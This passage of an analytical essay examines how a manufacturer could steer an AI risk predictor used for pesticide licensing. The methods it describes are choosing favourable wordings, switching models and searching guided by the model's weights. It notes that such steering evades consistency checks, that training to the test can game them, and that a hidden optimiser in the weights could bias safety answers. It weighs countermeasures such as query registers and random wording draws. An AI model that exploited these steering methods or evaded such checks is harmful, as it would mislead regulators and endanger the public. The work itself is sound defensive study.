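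A critic of the pesticide application can run all 4,000 combinations of wording and predictor for about $256 at Solberg's price, including a proof for each answer. Maziarz cites a finding that about half of preregistered psychology experiments did not report every hypothesis in their plans. Readers of those papers usually can't recover the missing results, whereas the regulator can run a missing query itself.

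Opponents can also respond much faster than in science. Maziarz explains that journals become more interested in contrary results once an effect has been published, so later findings often contradict early positive ones. An environmental group could search the same predictor for high answers on the day the manufacturer publishes its low one. The regulator would then see part of the range of answers the predictor can be steered to give.

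Queries are easy to repeat, but this makes steering harder only if critics change the wording or the model. When researchers repeat an experiment, new data bring new random errors, so a lucky result tends to disappear. A committed predictor with fixed settings will return the same mistaken prediction of 1.5% every time.

Critics also need access to the predictor, but the same access lets the manufacturer search for queries that give favorable answers. A regulator can prevent private searches by keeping the predictor secret, but this also prevents outside checks unless the regulator opens the predictor after applicants have registered their queries.

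### Selecting from exact answers

A p-value describes how often a procedure would give a misleading result, so forking paths in the procedure distort it. The predictor's 3% is instead a probability about the pesticide, and many Bayesians argue that selection cannot distort this kind of number.

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, illustrate their argument with a programme for premature and underweight babies at eight sites. If the programme works nowhere, testing each site separately gives a 34% chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by eight, which reduces the number of sites with a significant effect from seven to five. Gelman and colleagues instead fit a single model in which the eight effects come from a common distribution. The model moves each site's estimate towards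 the overall average, and moves it further when the site has less data. A surprisingly large effect at a small site shrinks the most, so Gelman and colleagues see no need for a separate correction for testing eight sites.

Gelman is also an author of the forking-paths argument. *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations* (2014) quotes his remark that he wrote a paper on why people usually needn't worry about multiple comparisons, but now spends much of his time worrying about them. The two positions are compatible because the worry is about p-values and similar unadjusted estimates, while the reassurance is about posteriors from a good model.

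For a predictor, the argument runs as follows. Let D be all the information that the predictor uses, and let its answer to query s be exactly P(yₛ | D). The manufacturer looks at many answers and picks one. All those answers follow from D, so learning which one it picked adds nothing to D:

P(yₛ | D, the manufacturer picked s) = P(yₛ | D)

Suppose a company has 200 candidate compounds and applies for a licence only for the one with the lowest answer, 1%. If the answers are exact, 1% is the correct probability for that compound, and the regulator doesn't need to adjust it for the other 199. This assumes the company chose using only the answers, because if it also had private information about the compound, its choice would itself be evidence.

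Gelman (2016), in *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem*, checked the general claim by simulating a million effects, with measurement error twice as large as the typical effect. Ordinary 95% intervals excluded zero in 73,774 cases, in which the average estimated size was 2.45 and the average true size only 0.56. Bayesian intervals based on the correct prior excluded zero in only 62 cases, in which the average estimated size was 0.95, close to the true average of 0.97.

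### The right prior

Gelman's result depends on the prior. A Bayesian analyst who considered every effect size equally likely beforehand would get the same estimates as the ordinary method and overstate the selected effects more than fourfold. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, shows that uninformative priors like this one require an adjustment for selection. Senn (2008), in *A note concerning a selection "paradox" of Dawid's*, also finds that conclusions after selection depend to a disturbing extent on how the analyst specifies the prior.

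A prior is "right" here if it matches how often the theories are true in the cases where people use the predictor. Bengio and colleagues assume a neutral prior, which is a weaker requirement because such a prior could still make the breakdown theory too likely for most new pesticides. The answers would then be honest, but the lowest would tend to be too low.

The argument also applies to only one prior at a time. If twenty builders committed exact posteriors based on different priors, the lowest answer would tend to come from a builder whose prior gave persistence too low a probability. Choosing among models can therefore bias the submitted answer even if no predictor makes an approximation error.

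### Selecting from answers with errors

Real predictors do make approximation errors, so a selected answer is likely to err in the direction of the selection. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this effect in business decisions. In its simplest example, a company chooses among three options that are all worth exactly zero. The company's estimates are right on average, but have random errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the company should expect to be disappointed by that amount. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) explains that with thirty options, the disappointment is about two standard deviations.

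*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Gelman's blog, stresses that the problem is an overly optimistic estimate of what the chosen option is worth, so the company may still have chosen well. A licence applicant benefits from an overly optimistic estimate because the regulator compares it with a fixed limit.

The expected disappointment from choosing the option with the highest estimate shrinks when the options' true values differ. In a correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007, it falls from 0.85 when three options have equal true values to 0.54 when those values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart. With larger differences, the highest estimate usually belongs to the best option. Paraphrases of one question all have the same correct answer, so a manufacturer that chooses among them can select only on differences in error.

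To see how the bias affects licences, suppose manufacturers apply to license 90 compounds. The honest risk is 3% for 72 of them and 1.8% for the other 18. An exact predictor answers correctly however the question is worded, so the regulator licenses only the 18 lower-risk compounds.

Now suppose each answer is equally likely to be correct, 1.2 percentage points too low, or 1.2 points too high, and the errors are independent across wordings. If each manufacturer asks once, a third of the 72 riskier compounds get an answer of 1.8% and pass. Twelve of the 18 safer ones also pass, half of them with an answer of 0.6%. If each manufacturer tries three wordings and submits the lowest answer, a riskier compound fails only when none of the three answers is too low. The probability of that is (2/3)³, or about 30%.

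| Answers | Licences | Average submitted answer of licensed compounds | Their average honest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, any number of wordings | 18 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| With errors, one wording | 36 | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| With errors, lowest of three wordings | 68 | 1.6% | 2.7% |

The second row involves no steering. The regulator's limit selects low answers, which are more often too low than too high. Searching over only three wordings then nearly doubles the number of licences.

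Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior. When each manufacturer asks once, 30 compounds get an answer of 1.8%, but 24 of them have an honest risk of 3%, so the regulator should read 1.8% as about 2.8% and refuse the licence. It should read 0.6% as 1.8%, since only the safer compounds can get that answer. It would then license six compounds, all correctly, and refuse twelve that deserved a licence. To make these corrections, it would have to know the size of the errors, the mix of compounds and the number of wordings each manufacturer tried. A manufacturer that has searched for a favourable wording has good reason to hide how many it tried.

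### When the recipient sees only part of the evidence

*“The” multiple comparisons problem* (2016), a blog post that replies to Gelman, distinguishes between drawing conclusions from one's own data and from what somebody else decides to publish. Bayesian inference automatically handles many comparisons when the data are one's own, but it doesn't automatically protect a reader from another person's choice of what to report.

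In *Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking*, Giordano (2025) gives the example of a dishonest research assistant who keeps taking measurements until one falls in a chosen range, then reports only that one. The assistant would have reported the same number whatever the truth was, so the number is not evidence, and the correct posterior is the same as the prior.

The same thing can happen with the pesticide's field trial. Before the trial, with a 25% probability of persistence, the predicted risk was 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 21% = 6%. One clean trial lowered it to 3%. But if the manufacturer had repeated the trial until the wells stayed clean and reported only the last attempt, it would eventually have had a clean trial to report under either theory, so the risk should stay at 6%. If it had been willing to run at most three trials, the risk should be about 4.6%. If the query's context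 mentions only a single clean trial, the predictor returns 3% in every case, which is the exact posterior for that context.

Stopping after the first clean trial does no harm if the manufacturer also reports the contaminated ones, because the predictor can then account for them. Scientist AI's separation of claims from observations would also help. If the context recorded that the manufacturer had submitted one clean trial, the predictor could allow for the chance that the manufacturer had left out others.

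In *Posterior-Hacking*, Simonsohn (2014) measured the effect of selective reporting in simulated experiments with no real effect. The simulated researcher could add participants, choose among three outcomes, drop a condition and drop outliers. With these options, the researcher had a 20.1% chance of getting a p-value below 0.01 and was about as likely (20.8%) to pass a common Bayesian test, which requires the data to be at least three times as probable if the effect exists as if it doesn't.

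The defence based on exact posteriors applies when a regulator receives the answer to the right question, computed from all the evidence, but not when it sees ten correct answers out of twelve and has to infer the total.

### Answers that constrain one another

Different analyses of the same data can usually give different results without contradicting each other. The teams that analysed red cards for Silberzahn and colleagues made different assumptions and adjusted for different variables, so they could all have calculated correctly and still got different answers. Some results are more closely linked, as when the average difference for all participants has to lie between the average differences for men and for women. But most choices of statistical model aren't connected in this way.

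A predictor's answers are logically tied to its answers to other questions. The probabilities of contaminated and clean groundwater must add up to 100%, and contamination at one particular site can't be more likely than contamination at one or more sites. If a manufacturer finds a wording that produces a mistaken answer of 1.5%, the answers to related questions don't change. If 99% of acceptable wordings give 2% or more, the regulator can nearly always show that the manufacturer's answer conflicts with another by picking a second wording at random.

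This makes it harder to steer the predictor by exploiting its errors, because the manufacturer needs an error that extends to any related query the regulator might ask. It makes no difference when the submitted answer is correct, as with a query about farmers who follow the label. It also doesn't require different predictors to agree, since one can coherently give 1.5% and another 3%.

### Searching by machine

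Gelman and Loken are mainly concerned with researchers who mean well and run a single analysis. Maziarz cites a count of nearly 7,000 ways to analyse a brain-imaging experiment, far more than even a determined p-hacker is likely to have time to try by hand. An AI agent that writes queries could easily try that many and use the answers to decide what to try next.

How much this helps depends on the errors. Suppose rewording the pesticide question changes the log-odds of the answer by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.15, so that about two-thirds of wordings give between 2.6% and 3.5%. If the errors are independent, the search goes as follows:

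| Wordings tried | Typical lowest answer | Chance that one is below 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | under 1% |
| 30 | 2.2% | 8% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 43% |
| 5,000 | 1.75% | almost 100% |

Each extra wording gains less than the one before, and going from 200 to 5,000 wordings lowers the typical answer by only a quarter of a point. Even so, a predictor this accurate would be fairly safe from a person who tries a few wordings, but not from a program that tries thousands.

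Intent also affects which remedies work. A researcher who learns about forking paths may start to register her analyses because she wants the right answer, but explaining the problem to the manufacturer would accomplish little.

### What still holds for an imperfect predictor

Someone could accept these differences and still defend the comparison by arguing that every available predictor only approximates the exact posterior, and that its errors play the same role as random variation in a dataset. The 90 compounds support this view. An answer of 1.8% deserved less trust when the manufacturer had tried three wordings than when it had tried one, just as a p-value deserves less trust when the researcher had more analyses to choose from.

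Forking paths also don't require p-values. Hofman and colleagues describe a study from research on how widely social media posts spread, where researchers judge models by predictive accuracy. A model could predict whether a post would get at least ten reposts with almost 100% accuracy, mostly because so few posts get that many. The model explained only about 35% of the variation when predicting the number of reposts. A researcher who tried both tasks could report the first result as a success and leave out the second.

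The comparison therefore holds for most people who will use a predictor, with one exception. Gelman and Loken's argument depends on analyses that a researcher never ran but would have run on other data. Nobody can observe these analyses, so she has to register her plan beforehand. A manufacturer learns nothing from a query it never ran, and a regulator that has every query and answer can take all of them into account without guessing what the manufacturer would have done otherwise.

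Suppose one of the 90 applicants gets 4.2% from its first wording and 1.8% from its second. The second answer alone suggests a risk of about 2.8%. The two together show that the honest risk is 3%, because in that example a compound with a risk of 1.8% can never get an answer of 4.2%. A company that hosts the predictor could keep a record of every query. But if the weights are public, the manufacturer can run the first query on its own computer without leaving a record.

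## What consistency and paraphrase checks can limit

Even if a regulator can't see which queries the manufacturer ran in private, it can ask the same committed predictor related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. These checks don't depend on what eventually happens to the groundwater, so the regulator can run them the day it receives the application.

### Dutch books

The usual argument for requiring consistent answers is that a gambler could profit from inconsistent ones. Suppose a bookmaker uses the predictor's answers as prices. A ticket that pays $100 if the pesticide "contaminates" groundwater costs $3.50, and one that pays $100 if it "pollutes" groundwater costs $1.50, although the statute gives both words the same meaning. A gambler sells the bookmaker a "contaminates" ticket and buys a "pollutes" ticket, gaining $2. If the compound exceeds the legal limit, the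 gambler collects $100 on one ticket and pays $100 on the other. If it doesn't, neither ticket pays anything. A set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens is called a Dutch book.

A set of answers allows a Dutch book exactly when it breaks the rules of probability. If the answers obey the rules, every combination of bets at those prices has an expected profit of zero, whereas a combination that always won would have a positive expected profit.

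The gambler's $2 proves that at least one of the two prices is wrong, but not which one. If no Dutch book exists, the answers are consistent with each other, but they could still all be wrong. For example, a predictor that gave 1% for contamination and 99% for clean groundwater under every wording would leave the gambler no way to guarantee a profit.

### Ten checks and two scores

Real predictors are never perfectly consistent, so a useful check has to measure how inconsistent they are. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used a separate measure for each rule, such as the gap in percentage points between paraphrases. Paleka and colleagues then developed two scores that apply to all the rules. They test ten:

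| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B) if A and B mean the same |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
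| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) |

The regulator's example already used the last rule, which connects the overall risk of 3% with the risks for farmers who follow the label and those who don't: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%.

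One of the scores, the arbitrage metric, is based on Dutch books. A gambler who could repeat bets at fixed prices would make unlimited money from even a tiny inconsistency, so Paleka and colleagues imagine a bookmaker whose prices move with each trade. A trader who moves a price from p to r earns ln r − ln p dollars if the event happens, and ln(1 − r) − ln(1 − p) dollars if it doesn't. The score is the largest profit a trader can guarantee.

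For two paraphrases with answers p and q, the trader moves both prices to the same value r. The total profit is then

2 ln r − ln p − ln q, if the event happens

2 ln(1 − r) − ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − q), if it doesn't

Raising r increases the profit in one case and reduces it in the other, so the guaranteed profit is largest when the two are equal. This gives

r = √(pq) / (√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))

Putting this r into either line gives the score, V:

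V = −2 ln(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))

If p and q are equal, the expression in brackets is 1 and the score is zero. The same formula works for a statement and its negation if q is 1 minus the answer to the negation. An answer of 95% for clean groundwater, for example, implies a 5% risk of contamination.

The other score, the frequentist metric, compares the inconsistency with random error. It imagines a forecaster that simulates the world 400 times and reports how often the event happened. If the true probability were 3%, its answers would typically be off by about 0.85 percentage points. For paraphrases, the score is

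|p − q| / √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. A pair fails if the score exceeds 0.129, which would happen by chance in about 1% of pairs from such a forecaster.

### A tolerance that fits the decision

A set of answers fails the arbitrage test if its score is 0.01 or more. Paleka and colleagues chose this threshold to match an example in which a forecaster gives one party a 50% chance of winning an American presidential election and the other 60%.

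The pesticide answers of 1.5% and 3.5% have an arbitrage score of

−2 ln(√(0.015 × 0.035) + √(0.985 × 0.965)) ≈ 0.004

and a frequentist score of 0.09. They pass both tests, even though one answer leads to a licence and the other to a refusal. In fact, if one wording gives 3%, a paraphrase can give anything from about 0.55% to 7.3% and still pass the arbitrage test.

This isn't a mistake in the metric. The threshold is reasonable for comparing forecasters across thousands of questions, but it has nothing to do with a 2% limit. The regulator should instead ask how high the score would be if another wording brought the answer down to exactly 2%:

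| Answer to the regulator's own wording | Score if a paraphrase gives 2% |
|---|---|
| 2.1% | 0.00001 |
| 3% | 0.001 |
| 5% | 0.007 |
| 10% | 0.03 |
| 40% | 0.31 |

At a threshold of 0.01, the check protects the decision only if the predictor's answer to the regulator's own wording is more than about 5.7%. For the 3% pesticide, the threshold would have to be about ten times stricter. No single threshold suits every compound, because the tolerable gap depends on how far the answer is from the limit.

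A simpler rule follows from this, under which the check fails whenever two answers that should agree fall on opposite sides of 2%. Small differences in the answers between wordings would then be harmless for a pesticide with a 40% risk, but almost any difference could matter for one with a 2.1% risk.

Stricter tests also fail honest answers more often. In the earlier search example, about two-thirds of wordings give answers between 2.6% and 3.5%. With a threshold of 0.001, about one in twelve random pairs of wordings would fail even without any steering. A failure therefore gives the regulator a reason to look further but isn't evidence that the manufacturer cheated.

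### From tested wordings to untested ones

A paraphrase tolerance limits steering if it holds for every acceptable wording. If the answers to any two acceptable wordings differ by at most one percentage point, rewording can't move the answer by more than one point. If the tolerance instead applies only between each wording and the regulator's, answers could span two points, because one could be a point above the regulator's answer and another a point below. But if the regulator's wording gives 3%, a manufacturer still couldn't get below 2% by rewording.

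Each new wording should be compared with the same reference wording. If the regulator instead compared it with the previous wording and accepted any answer within 0.2 percentage points, a manufacturer could move the answer from 3% to 1.8% in six accepted steps.

Nobody can test every acceptable wording. Suppose the regulator tries 200 random wordings and none gives an answer below 2%. The share of acceptable wordings that give an answer below 2% could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.015)^200 is about 0.05. If the share were 1.5%, a manufacturer that tried 200 random wordings of its own would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

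To be 95% confident that the manufacturer has at most a 5% chance of success, the regulator would need about 58 clean tests for every wording the manufacturer might try, or about 292,000 tests for 5,000 wordings. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for a query with a proof, the tests would cost about $19,000, which may be acceptable for an important licence.

But even this assumes that the manufacturer searches at random, and Fluri and colleagues found that a guided search can do much better. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human player, which rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning, so the rating should stay the same. It changed by more than 0.75 in about one in 10,000 random positions. The team then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly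 alters and recombines the positions that gave the largest inconsistencies. For the strongest version of the program, this found up to nine times as many failures as random search. It found fewer small differences but more large ones.

Their legal experiment is closer to the pesticide case. A BERT-based language model was given the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and predicted whether a violation had occurred. When Fluri and colleagues paraphrased one fact at random, the prediction changed only in cases where the predicted probability of a violation was already close to 50%. They then used the model's internal weights to find the fact that most influenced its prediction, and paraphrased that fact instead. This reversed half of the predictions that no violation had occurred. A regulator that tested only random paraphrases would have thought the model very steady.

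If the committed weights are public, a manufacturer can search in the same way, finding the words that most affect the answer and changing them. The model in the legal experiment is old and small, and a better predictor should be harder to steer. Even then, a guided search could find errors that random tests miss, because random tests only measure how common errors are.

### Which kinds of steering the checks catch

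Checks work best against answers that come from different sources. Suppose the manufacturer has to submit answers to both the question and its negation. It takes the 1.2% risk of contamination from one of the three predictors in the earlier mixture example, but the predictor that gives a 5% risk answers the negation, with 95%. The pair has an arbitrage score of

−2 ln(√(0.012 × 0.05) + √(0.988 × 0.95)) ≈ 0.013

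and fails. The manufacturer can avoid this easily by using the 1.2% predictor for both questions. If that predictor is coherent, it returns 98.8% for the negation and the score is zero.

The next table applies the published arbitrage threshold, and the stricter rule based on the 2% limit, to several ways of steering the 3% pesticide:

| Way of steering | Answers the regulator compares | Threshold of 0.01 | Rule based on the 2% limit |
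|---|---|---|---|
| A favourable wording | 1.5% and 3.5% | Passes (0.004) | Fails |
| Different models for the question and its negation | 1.2% and an implied 5% | Fails (0.013) | Fails |
| Different models for northern and southern sites | Twelve answers that add up to 0.6%, and 3% for the whole event | Passes (0.009) | Fails |
| A condition that farmers follow the label | 1% and 11%, which average to the overall 3% | Passes (0) | Passes |
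| Ten true answers out of twelve | 0.5% for ten sites, 2.5% for the other two and 3% in total | Passes (0) | Passes |
| One coherent model chosen from twenty | 1.2% under every wording | Passes (0) | Passes |

The third row applies the same calculation to twelve sites instead of two statements. Switching models in that case cuts the total risk to a fifth of its real value, yet the answers still barely pass at the published threshold.

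A stricter tolerance would not change the last three rows. The answers about compliant farmers and about ten of the sites are correct, so a check would find no contradiction in them. A coherent model's answers can conflict only with those of other models, and a consistency check doesn't detect this because it compares a predictor only with itself.

An exact predictor with a doctored prior would pass all ten checks too, because its answers follow coherently from that prior. Bengio and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the network's weights contain a hidden optimiser, which would give generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. To show that this is unlikely, they rely on their argument about training rather than on consistency checks.

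### How consistent AI forecasters are

Paleka and colleagues ran the checks on language models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. They collected 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and used 1,000 more that a language model had written from news articles. GPT-4o then turned these into sets of related questions, such as a question and its paraphrase. When a set combined different questions, a model first rated how relevant they were to each other, to avoid combining unrelated topics such as rice harvests in Sri Lanka and the value of SpaceX. Most forecasters answered 5,000 sets, with each question asked separately.

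Even at the lenient threshold, o1-mini failed 56% of the paraphrase checks built from the platforms' questions and 53% of those built from news. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model that answered without reasoning first, failed 27% of the paraphrase checks built from news, so more reasoning did not guarantee more consistency.

The researchers had a further purpose, which was to judge forecasters before anyone knew the outcomes. They therefore compared each forecaster's consistency with its Brier score on the questions that had since been settled. A correlation of 1 would mean that the less consistent forecasters were always less accurate, in exact proportion. With the arbitrage metric, it was 0.62 for all the checks together on the platform questions and 0.49 on the news questions. Individual checks differed widely:

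| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |

The set of forecasters was small, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may be both more consistent and more accurate. A general knowledge test also correlated with forecasting accuracy, at 0.55 and 0.38. For the regulator, the weak correlation for paraphrases on news questions is the most relevant. A predictor that gives the same answer to every paraphrase is harder to steer by rewording, but its forecast may be no more accurate.

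More recent models do much better on some tasks. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven of them on whether a direct answer matches the average over possible explanations. This matters for Scientist AI, which can answer either way. For the pesticide, a direct answer of 3% should match the average over the breakdown and persistence theories, 0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 21%. Potash's questions had the same form. In one, the model directly estimated how likely a factory was to close, given conflicting reports from news sources that might be careful or careless. In separate sessions, it gave the probability that a source was careful and the probability of closure in each case.

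The two routes differed by 1.5 percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. In log-odds, the gaps were 0.08 and 0.12, compared with 0.37 for the least coherent model, Claude Haiku 5.5. All seven models did well on simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all the possibilities must add up to 100%. By contrast, the GPT-5.1 forecaster of Yuan and colleagues often gave a question and its negation probabilities that were far from adding up to 100%. One possible reason is that Potash put all the evidence in the prompt, whereas the forecaster searched the news separately for each version of a question.

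Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate inconsistencies that change with the wording from those that persist. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several wordings should remove much of the problem. Gemini's gaps mostly persisted, and averaging would not remove those. The work is a single-author preprint with wide margins of error. It used only questions with answers between 10% and 90%, so it can't show how these models behave near 3%.

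Large gaps between the direct answer and the average over the explanations were a useful warning. For every model, the direct answer's error was at least twice as large on questions with large gaps as on those with small ones. But which method was more accurate depended on the model. When the gap was large, the average was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% for Haiku. So if one method gives 1.5% and the other 3%, the manufacturer will argue for 1.5%, and the check does not show which figure is more accurate.

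### Training to the test

Builders can train a predictor to pass the checks, which could make it better or merely harder to fault. Paleka and colleagues tried a simple version, without any training. Their ArbitrageForecaster takes a question, writes its negation or a paraphrase, puts both to an ordinary forecaster, and moves the answers to the consistent price r that a trader would choose. For paraphrases, this price is an average in log-odds, so answers of 1.5% and 3.5% become 2.3%. They also applied the method to its own output, up to four times over. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini on the news questions, where lower is better in every row:

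| Measure | No correction | Negation corrected four times | Paraphrase corrected four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation score | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 |
| Paraphrase score | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Conditional score | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 |
| Average of all ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 |

Each correction improved consistency on the check it targeted. Correcting for negation made the forecaster less consistent overall and less accurate, while correcting for paraphrases helped a little. Across their experiments, Paleka and colleagues saw no reliable improvement in accuracy or on checks they had not corrected for. The corrected forecaster isn't fully consistent on the targeted check either. If it first gives three successive paraphrases 50%, 60% and 70%, the correction changes the first to about 55% and the second to about 65%, because it averages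 each forecast with the next.

Fluri and colleagues had found a similar pattern with prompts. Telling GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering reduced its serious negation failures (more than 20 percentage points) from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its serious paraphrase failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. They also told the model to restate each question in a standard form and answer that instead. This should have made its answers to paraphrases more alike, but it didn't help, partly because the model produced different standard forms for different paraphrases.

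Training for accuracy has also had mixed effects on consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to forecast events. Compared with the original model, its violations on the arbitrage metric fell by 15% across all checks and by 33% on paraphrase checks, but rose by 46% on negation checks. A regulator that checked only paraphrases would have missed the increase in negation violations.

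The most encouraging result comes from Yuan and colleagues, who trained a second model to reconcile their forecaster's answers to related questions. They rewarded it for both consistency and accuracy, and gave it the reasoning behind each answer. The second model removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency, depending on the check, and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without access to the reasoning, it improved the score by only 2.7%. Prompting a language model to make the answers consistent removed every violation they measured but made the Brier score 4% worse. Perfect consistency is therefore easy to produce, and the gain in accuracy seems to come mainly from the evidence in the reasoning. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews related work, including a proposal to reward forecasters for consistency during training.

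Scientist AI would go further, because its training objective penalises inconsistent probabilities from the start. Bengio and colleagues still describe the network's direct answers as "potentially incoherent", which is one reason for the slower mode that averages over explanations.

Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency scores may learn only to score well. In the extreme case, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. They suggest having an adversary write new checks that the model is likely to fail. The regulator could do something similar by choosing its checks after the builder has committed. The builder could still train the predictor to be consistent in general, but couldn't prepare it for particular questions.

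### Who decides that two wordings are equivalent

A paraphrase check depends on correctly judging that two questions mean the same thing. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand and still thought they might have missed some that could plausibly describe different events. Later studies use too many questions to check by hand, so language models do most of the checking.

Yuan and colleagues had one model write the related questions and another judge them. The judge approved 1,580 of 1,581 negations but only 369 of 404 larger sets of outcomes. The researchers then read 50 approved cases of each type and found no mistakes. As with the 200 clean wordings, there could still be some. At 95% confidence, the judge could have been wrong in up to 5.8% of the approved cases of each type.

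An error rate of this size hardly affects an average over thousands of questions, but a manufacturer can look for the errors. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 1% of the wordings it should reject, and the manufacturer submits 200 near-paraphrases that all describe less likely events. The judge would approve two of them on average. If one of those two is about a well's yearly average when the law refers to any single sample, the predictor correctly returns 1.5%, and the regulator mistakes this for the answer to its own question.

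A judge could also be too strict and reject a genuine paraphrase, so that a real inconsistency never reaches the regulator. A manufacturer whose wording got 1.5% has reason to argue that the regulator's wording, which got 3%, means something slightly different.

The predictor can help settle such disputes. As shown earlier, the probabilities of two statements can differ by at most the probability that exactly one of them is true. The regulator can ask for that probability directly. If "contaminate" and "pollute" have the same statutory definition, the predictor should return almost zero, so a gap of two percentage points would be inconsistent. If one question is about a single sample and the other about a yearly average, it should return at least 1.5%, which accounts for the difference between 3% and 1.5%. This avoids an all-or-nothing judgement about equivalence, although the predictor may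 also get this extra question wrong.

The check can't determine which of the two events the law is about, so someone still has to read the statute, and should do so without knowing the predictor's answers. An official who already knows that one wording gives 1.5% and the other 3% can steer the result by deciding which wording counts.

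## Fixing questions and selection rules in advance

An official who fixes the wording of a question before anyone has seen an answer can't choose the wording based on the answer it produces. The same applies to fixing the choice of question, the model and the method of combining answers, so a regulator could commit to how it will use the predictor as well as to the predictor itself. It could register its queries in advance, write them from a template, draw the wording at random, log every query and let an opposing party add questions.

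### Registers and templates

A query register is a public, dated list of the queries that will decide an application, with the limit that applies to each answer. If the regulator writes the entries, the manufacturer can no longer divide the event into twelve sites, assume that farmers follow the label, or replace a single sample with a yearly average. The regulator can't quietly raise the limit from 2% to 4% either. But if the predictor mistakenly returns 1.5% for the registered wording, the decision will still rest on that answer.

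*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) calls a registration timestamp "a record, not a gate", because it exposes later changes to a prediction but doesn't stop researchers from designing a bad test. The project also included software meant to block publication unless a registration predated the final results. Earlier versions described this software as guarding commands that the code never matched. A regulator could build a similar check into the deployment software, so that it releases an answer for licensing only if the query is on the register. The regulator should test this check by sending an unregistered query.

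The regulator can't register a query about a compound that nobody has invented yet, but it can register a template:

*At least one groundwater sample from [area] will contain more than the legal limit of [compound] or its breakdown products within ten years of a licence for [crop] at [dose].*

The manufacturer then controls only the blanks. It could still steer the prediction by drawing the area to exclude a wet valley, or by using a brand name that the predictor associates with a safer product. The regulator therefore has to define what may go into each blank, for example a chemical registry number and a standard map.

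Hofman and colleagues split the registration of predictive models in a similar way. Researchers register the problem before they train any model, and register again before they use the test data. Before the first registration, they may check for missing values but may not examine how the data relate to the outcome. A regulator could likewise use old pesticides to check that the predictor interprets the template correctly, as long as the regulator doesn't try the template on a pending application.

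### Drawing the wording at random

A template can also generate many wordings of one query. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) used a language model to replace words with synonyms and list every substitution. A separate process changed the sentence structure but kept the words, for instance by turning active sentences into passive ones. A template with four variable features and five options for each produces 5⁴ = 625 wordings. At Solberg's price, the regulator could ask all of them for $40. Ten such features would produce nearly ten million wordings, so the regulator would have to take a sample.

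The features that a question template varies should include sentence structure. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* found that turning verbs into nouns moved the labels by 16.5 percentage points, about five times as much as replacing words with synonyms. A template that varied only the synonyms could make a predictor look much steadier than it is.

If a public draw picks the sample after the manufacturer has filed its final application, nobody can choose the wording. The draw needs random numbers that nobody can predict or control. The American standards institute, NIST, regularly publishes 512 random bits with a timestamp and a signature (*Interoperable Randomness Beacons*). One aim is to keep auditors from biasing a selection and to keep the people they audit from knowing it in advance. Lotteries can serve the same purpose. Eastlake's *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee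 (NomCom) Random Selection* (2004) recommends them to the body that sets internet standards because no reasonable person would think that body controls a lottery.

The regulator also has to fix how the random bits select a wording. Brandão (2021), in *Randomness Beacon Applications*, points out that public randomness needs to be paired with a precise deterministic procedure. CryptoExperts' *Million Dollar Curve* shows why the procedure should be fixed before the random numbers are known. The company wanted to generate an elliptic curve, a mathematical object used in encryption, without anyone being able to hide a weakness in its constants. It committed to the design in January 2016 and planned to take the random numbers from lotteries in February. Its tutorial also includes a practice curve generated from lotteries held in October 2015. CryptoExperts warns readers not to trust that curve,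 because it wrote the design in December, when it already knew the lottery results and could have chosen a procedure that turned them into a weak curve.

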